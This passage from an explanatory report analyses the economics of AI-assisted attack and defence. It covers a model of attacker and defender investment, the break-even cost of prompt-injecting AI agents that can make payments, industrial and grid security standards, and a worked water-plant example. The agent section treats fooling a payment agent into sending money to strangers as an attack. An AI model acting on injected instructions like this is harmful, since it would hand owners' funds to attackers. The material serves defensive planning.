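Attackers and defenders can both buy more AI, and Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the resulting race. A defender invests an amount d in AI and an attacker invests a. The chance of a break-in through one entrance is

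q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)],

where q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, δ is how effective the defender's AI is, and s is how much useful security data it has. Bono's main assumption is that the attacker's investment does two things. It raises h, and it also lowers δ, because attackers use AI to find ways around the particular defences they face. The share of effectiveness that the defender loses is the *adversarial discount*.

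Suppose q₀ is 20% and the defender's investment makes δds equal to 3. With h at 1, the chance of a break-in is 5.9%. If the attacker's AI then doubles h, the chance rises to 11.1%, and if it also halves δ, to 16.7%. About half of the total increase comes from undermining the defence. A company with no AI defence has nothing to undermine, so investing more in defence can at first give the attacker a reason to invest more too. Once the defence is strong enough, further attacks stop being worthwhile.

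Bono's central result concerns companies with many entrances, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. He compares how much one more unit of attack raises the risk with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. At the start of the race, the ratio is

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))],

where N is the number of entrances, α is how quickly AI strengthens attacks at first, and δ₀ is the defence's effectiveness before attackers adapt. The exponent ρ expresses how thinly the defender's capacity to analyse data spreads as entrances multiply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (it divides equally among them). Finally, γ is how far a warning at one entrance helps to detect attacks at the others, from 0 to 1. Below 1, the ratio favours the defender.

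With α = 1, δ₀s = 2, ρ = 1 and ten entrances, R₀ is 5 if warnings don't help elsewhere (γ = 0) and 0.5 if they help fully (γ = 1). It drops below 1 once γ exceeds 0.44. When γ and ρ are both 1, N cancels out, so a company with a thousand entrances has the same R₀ as a company with one. Bono concludes that combining warnings matters more than buying more AI, and that companies will share too few warnings with each other because most of the benefit goes to others.

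The model contains no data, so it can't show whether real attackers are ahead. It treats all entrances as equally valuable and takes γ as given, although combining warnings costs money. A low R₀ describes only the start of the race, before the attacker's AI has weakened the defence.

In an extension of the model, simple attacks can remain worthwhile after hardening. An attack that moves through several entrances leaves traces at each, and a defender who combines them is more likely to notice it. Above a certain level of γ, attackers do better with a simple attack on one entrance. Bono adds that an attacker with a great deal to gain, such as a state, will change methods rather than give up. The model has such a level of γ because he assumes that elaborate attacks are worthwhile when γ is low but not when it is high, so the practical question is whether real companies ever reach it.

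This is consistent with the iPhone prices because the defences work differently. Attackers have to do more to get past Apple's protections, but doing more across a company's systems makes them more likely to be detected. A company that relies on detection and leaves a default password in place would push attackers towards the crudest method available.

### Is attacking getting expensive fast enough?

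Whether an agent with money to spend is worth attacking depends on how much it can pay out compared with the attacker's break-even value. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 1% of the time. The attacker breaks even at $10, a fiftieth of the $500 that Bankr's agent may now send per day by default. If developers cut the success rate to 0.1%, the break-even value rises to $100. But if owners raise the limit to $5,000 in the meantime, the agent can again pay out 50 times the break-even value, and the attacker's profit per success grows from $490 to $4,900.

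An owner can raise an agent's spending limit in a minute, but making a model ten times harder to fool takes its developer months and may not succeed. For agents that read strangers' messages and can make payments, the cost of an attack is therefore probably rising more slowly than the value of what an attacker could steal. The fortyfold increase that AISI measured would outpace most growth in spending limits if prompt injections had become harder at the same rate, but nobody has shown that they have. Up-to-date iPhones are better protected because a new exploit chain costs millions and attackers risk losing it each time they use it.

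Much of the evidence needed to settle this is missing. There is no public series of tests in which the same attackers, with the same budget, attack successive agents. Developers report success rates, but rarely what the attempts cost or how many a real attacker could make before someone closed the account. Nobody publishes how many agents can spend money, or how much they can spend. Criminals advertise injection tools by subscription, but there are no confirmed prices for a message that works against a particular agent.

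Developers could supply one of these figures by copying Apple, which offers $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's protection against malicious programs, and says that nobody has demonstrated one. An AI developer could offer a fixed reward to anyone who gets an agent that can make payments to send money to a stranger, and publish how long the reward goes unclaimed. If someone claimed a $10,000 reward within a day, owners would have good reason not to let that agent spend $10,000.

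## Standards that fit the defence to the consequences or to the attacker

An unclaimed reward gives an owner some idea of how hard an AI agent is to fool, but the owner still has to decide how much protection is enough. Engineers who protect power grids, reactors and factories have written standards for that decision. Some are consequence-based and require more protection where a failure would do more harm. Others are attacker-based: they describe an attacker and require enough protection to stop them.

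### The grid rules and Idaho's method

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes critical infrastructure protection (CIP) rules for the security of the grid. Under *CIP-002-8*, owners sort their computer systems into high, medium and low impact, so that protection is "commensurate with the adverse impact" of losing or misusing them. Most of the criteria are electrical quantities. A control centre that balances the grid is high impact if it covers at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation. A system that several generating units share is medium impact if it could disrupt 1,500 MW at one site within 15 minutes. Equipment that cuts customers off to protect the grid is medium impact if it can cut 300 MW or more "without human operator initiation".

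An owner can work out whether a substation is medium impact without knowing anything about attackers. Each power line of 200 to 299 kilovolts (kV) counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300. A substation is medium impact if it has more than 3,000 points and connects to at least three other substations. Four 230 kV lines total only 2,800 points, but a fifth brings the total to 3,500.

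These thresholds apply to one system or site at a time. Suppose a power station has three 500 MW units. If one computer system controls all three, that system is medium impact. If each unit has its own system, none of the systems meets the 1,500 MW criterion. The separation is an improvement, because an intruder who breaks into one system can stop only a third of the station. But if all three systems have the same password, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one.

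Thirty wind farms of 100 MW each may all be rated low impact, even though together they add up to 3,000 MW, as much as a high-impact control centre covers. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse* explains that the low rating covers all applicable assets that are rated neither high nor medium, so many assets fall into it. In 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on one day, which showed that a coordinated attack on such sites is practical.

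The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's rules in the United States, responded to this risk in March 2026 by announcing new baseline controls against coordinated attacks on low-impact systems (FERC, 2026). Owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect the login information in transit and detect malicious communications, according to a description of the proposed rule in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). When it proposed to approve the rule, FERC also asked the public how threats to low-impact systems were evolving, which would be irrelevant to a standard based purely on consequences.

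In Idaho National Laboratory's *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, a team first chooses a few events that an organisation could not tolerate, such as the destruction of a transformer that takes a year to replace. The team maps the systems, suppliers and people on which each event depends and works out how an attacker could cause it. It then changes the engineering so that the attack fails or does less damage.

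A team using the method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network, but considers the attacker only after choosing the consequence. The best remedies work against any attacker. For the boiler described earlier, one might be a mechanical switch that cuts the burner when the water is low and that no computer can override.

### Assumed attackers, from reactors to model weights

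Nuclear regulators use a *design-basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The public part of the American version includes well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed", help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. American rules do not require a reactor's design to withstand an attack by an enemy state. NERC exempts computer systems that nuclear plants protect under these separate nuclear rules.

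IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. Levels 2 to 4 each describe the means, resources, skill and motivation of a deliberate attacker.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skill | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
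| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the owner of a plant divides it into zones of equipment with similar risk and sets a target level for each zone based on threat and risk. An office printer and a safety controller can therefore have different targets.

The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends at least level 2 for industrial products, because level 1 covers only casual or coincidental misuse. The institute created a certification programme based on the standard, so it benefits if buyers ask for certified products. Its argument is still sound, because scanning the internet for default passwords is deliberate.

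*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for a different asset, a model's *weights*. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Each level is designed to stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
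| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable agencies in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's figures are easier to argue about than IEC's "moderate resources", which could mean almost anything. RAND's scale also accounts for the equipment and access that attackers already have. It treats motivation as the priority an attacker gives to a target, so the same intelligence agency can be a level 4 attacker against one company and a level 5 attacker against another, depending on how much it wants each company's weights.

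An owner using such a scale still has to judge which attacker to expect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the five levels to the know-how behind AI models, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out the protection an owner probably needs against a given attacker. Know-how is harder to protect than model weights, since an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

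The grid rules measure stakes, and IEC and RAND classify attackers by what they can do, so neither approach measures capturable value directly. Stakes are a fair substitute for it in the case of a power grid, because the attackers most likely to cause a blackout want the harm itself. But stakes can be misleading for an AI agent with a wallet, because a thief is interested only in what the agent can send.

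### Whether to use AI at all

Marcus Comiter proposed in 2019 that organisations should ask whether a job is suitable for AI before they try to secure the system that does it. His test, in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, has five questions:

- How much value does the AI system add?
- How easily could someone attack it?
- How much damage would an attack do?
- What would it cost to go without the system?
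- Is there an alternative that doesn't use AI?

The outcome can be full autonomy, AI with some degree of human oversight, or no AI.

Comiter applies the test to a filter that removes extremist posts from a social network. Such a filter is easy to attack, but a successful attack at worst makes it useless, and he considers that no worse than never having had a filter. Nothing else can handle the volume of posts, so he judges the job suitable for AI. The comparison only works if the network hasn't dismissed its human moderators since adopting the filter.

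Comiter wanted regulators to require security programmes, including the test, for high-risk uses and leave them optional for others. A company that made a good-faith effort might face milder consequences after an attack. Comiter counts the likelihood of an attack as part of the damage, but he doesn't ask separately what an attacker would gain, so someone who followed the test's five questions literally could rate a tumour classifier as badly exposed even though strangers ordinarily gain nothing by fooling it.

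In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for operators who put AI into operational technology (OT). Much as Comiter asks about alternatives, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is still the best choice, operators should test it away from the live process, keep an inventory of AI components and log their inputs and outputs. They should also require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and let operators switch it off.

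The agencies are stricter about AI systems that act than about those that advise. They warn that if AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices. They therefore advise operators to limit AI control that has no "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision). Operators should also define safe limits and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and invent plausible information.

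CISA and its partners also warn that attackers could use the data collected for an AI system, which may include years of sensor readings in one place, to plan an attack with a more targeted physical effect. Engineering diagrams and descriptions of how equipment operates are especially valuable to attackers. An AI project could therefore give intruders some of the process knowledge that they have mostly lacked. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network, to keep intruders from also using the system to reach that network.

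This advice is voluntary. The agencies don't rank attackers or set levels of protection, so an operator who follows the advice still has to decide how much protection to buy. They also note that current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems.

### An illustration: chlorine at a small water plant

The plant and prices in the following example are invented, and a real assessor might choose different levels. The plant treats 10 million litres of water a day for 3,000 households and local businesses. It adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 20 kg a day. In the advisory version, an AI system recommends a dose and an operator enters it. In the automatic version, the AI system sends the dose to the pump's controller.

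If the AI saves a tenth of the chlorine at $3 per kg, the plant saves about $2,190 a year. A conventional controller can already adjust the dose to the flow, so AI at a plant this small would probably fail both Comiter's test and the agencies' business case. A plant fifty times the size would save about $110,000 a year, which might be worth having. The owner of the small plant might still go ahead, perhaps because experienced operators are retiring.

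A team that starts from consequences would first pick the worst events, which are a dangerous overdose and undisinfected water reaching the town. These events are the same in both versions, but the versions differ in how a wrong answer could reach the water.

In the advisory version, a false recommendation takes effect only if the operator accepts it. If he notices nine in ten, an intruder who gets one try succeeds 10% of the time, and one who gets 20 tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator's approval is therefore good protection only if the plant investigates the first recommendation he rejects. He also needs a chlorine reading that doesn't come through the AI system, because a false sensor value could both cause a wrong recommendation and lead him to accept it.

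In the automatic version, a wrong answer takes effect unless engineers have built something to stop it. A pump that can deliver 500 kg of chlorine a day would, at full speed and normal flow, raise the dose to 50 milligrams per litre. A smaller pump that can deliver only 40 kg a day could not go above 4 milligrams at normal flow, which is the US limit for the annual average in drinking water. If the flow fell to a quarter and the pump kept running at full speed, the dose would reach 16 milligrams, so a circuit that the AI can't change must also lower the pump's maximum speed as the flow falls. A small pump doesn't help if the attacker switches it off, so the plant also needs a separate chlorine meter that closes the outlet when the reading is too low.

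A team that starts from the attacker would assess the same plant differently. To do harm in the advisory version, an intruder has to change a recommendation and then get a person to accept it. The team could reasonably assume an opportunist with simple tools and generic skills, which corresponds to IEC level 2.

In the automatic version, an intruder may only need to falsify a reading or change a target. The AI system adjusts the pump speed in response, so the intruder needn't find out which of the controller's numbers sets it. People with less skill can therefore affect the water, and the plant becomes more useful to people who want to frighten or hurt the town. The owner should plan for the strongest attacker with a plausible reason to attack. That might now be a politically motivated group or a state, so level 3 would be reasonable for both the pump and the AI system that controls it.

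| | AI recommends the dose | AI sets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must get past | The AI system and the operator | The AI system |
| Assumed attacker | An opportunist with generic skills | A group with industrial skills, moderate resources and a wish to do harm |
| IEC target level | 2 | 3 |
| Defences against the attacker | Strong logins and no route from the AI system to the pump | Strong logins, strict control of the AI's inputs and settings, and monitoring of its commands |
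| Defences against the consequences | An independent chlorine reading and an investigation of odd advice | Fixed limits on the pump, an independent shut-off, and a return to conventional dosing |

Attacker-based levels lead mainly to better logins, separation and monitoring, whereas consequence-driven engineering leads to a smaller pump. An owner with little money would probably do best to buy the pump first. But an intruder could still stop chlorination if the pump's controller had its default password, even with the smaller pump and a well-protected AI system.

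RAND's scale could help describe the plant's attackers, but its protective measures would need rewriting. They are designed to keep a file from leaving a laboratory, whereas the plant needs to block false commands from outside.

### Attackers who outgrow their description

The skill column in IEC's levels has become less reliable. A few years ago, an owner might have chosen level 2 because opportunists didn't understand industrial controllers. The intrusion in Monterrey and Booz Allen's tests suggest that an AI model can now supply some of that understanding. An attacker with generic skills and a capable model may match level 3 for skill but only level 2 for motivation, and the standard has no row for that combination.

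Money and working time are also unreliable measures of what an attacker can do. The man who robbed online retailers in 2026 spent about $7,000 in four weeks, which would put him at level 2 on RAND's scale if he worked alone. But with AI agents, a level 2 attacker can do more than when RAND published the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

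Owners could keep the labels and update what they assume each attacker can do. Each year, for example, they could give a tester with generic skills a week and $1,000 to spend on the newest available models to try to reach a copy of the dosing system. If the tester succeeded, a defence designed for level 2 would no longer qualify as level 2, even though nobody had changed it.

An assessment of consequences stays accurate for longer than an assessment of attackers, because a given overdose does the same harm whoever causes it. The consequences change when the plant changes, for instance when an owner lets an advisory system take control. NERC requires owners to review their categories at least every 15 months. But reviewing each site separately would miss how AI affects the number of sites one person can attack at once. If attacking 30 small farms becomes as easy as attacking one, the consequence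 to plan for is the loss of all 30.

### Defence that a small utility can afford

Few water utilities could pay for a defence against a state. Keeping one security analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, five analysts would cost $750,000 a year. That is $250 a year per household for a utility with 3,000 households, and $1.50 a year per household in a city with 500,000.

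The team might still miss intruders as patient as Volt Typhoon. Small utilities can share analysts, and in Bono's model, combining warnings helps defenders most. If one team could watch 100 utilities of this size, it would cost each household $2.50. A shared team would probably stop many opportunists, but it wouldn't enable a small town to keep out an intelligence service.

The nuclear rules suggest a more realistic division of labour. They don't require a reactor's owner to defeat an enemy state, and it would be odd to require more of a small water utility. The utility could protect itself against opportunists, assume that a state can get into its systems, and limit the harm an intruder could do to the water. Governments would have to be responsible for deterring states and warning the utility.

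Owners can also mistake a documented security level for protection. IEC 62443 distinguishes the level an owner wants, the level a product can provide and the level the installed system achieves. A controller that could meet level 3 won't achieve it if the installer leaves a remote connection unprotected. NERC accepts dated lists as evidence that an owner has sorted its grid systems into categories, but these lists don't show that a medium-impact system would withstand an attack.

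Nuclear plants have to do more. In the United States, mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years. Such testing is harder at the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions, and no laboratory can hire 1,000 state hackers for years to test its defences against such an operation. Even at lower levels, a few tests prove little, because if ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

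Limits in the physical process are easier to check. An engineer can run the chlorine pump at full speed into a bucket and measure how much comes out, and the result doesn't depend on how clever the next attacker is. But a pump that can't overdose the town also can't deliver an unusually large dose when the river is badly polluted. Attackers may also cause an outage by sending false readings that make the protection close the outlet. The town would then depend on its water tower until the operators could restart the plant.

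Manual fallback has worked in several attacks, including those on the Ukrainian grid and Minnesota's water systems, but it works only while there are people who know how to run the plant. CISA and its partners warn that operators may lose manual skills if they rely heavily on AI, and the owner in the example adopted AI because experienced staff were leaving. The plant could switch the AI system off for a day each month and let the newest operator set the dose by hand. That would cost little more than some extra chlorine, and the owner would learn before an attack if the operator couldn't manage.
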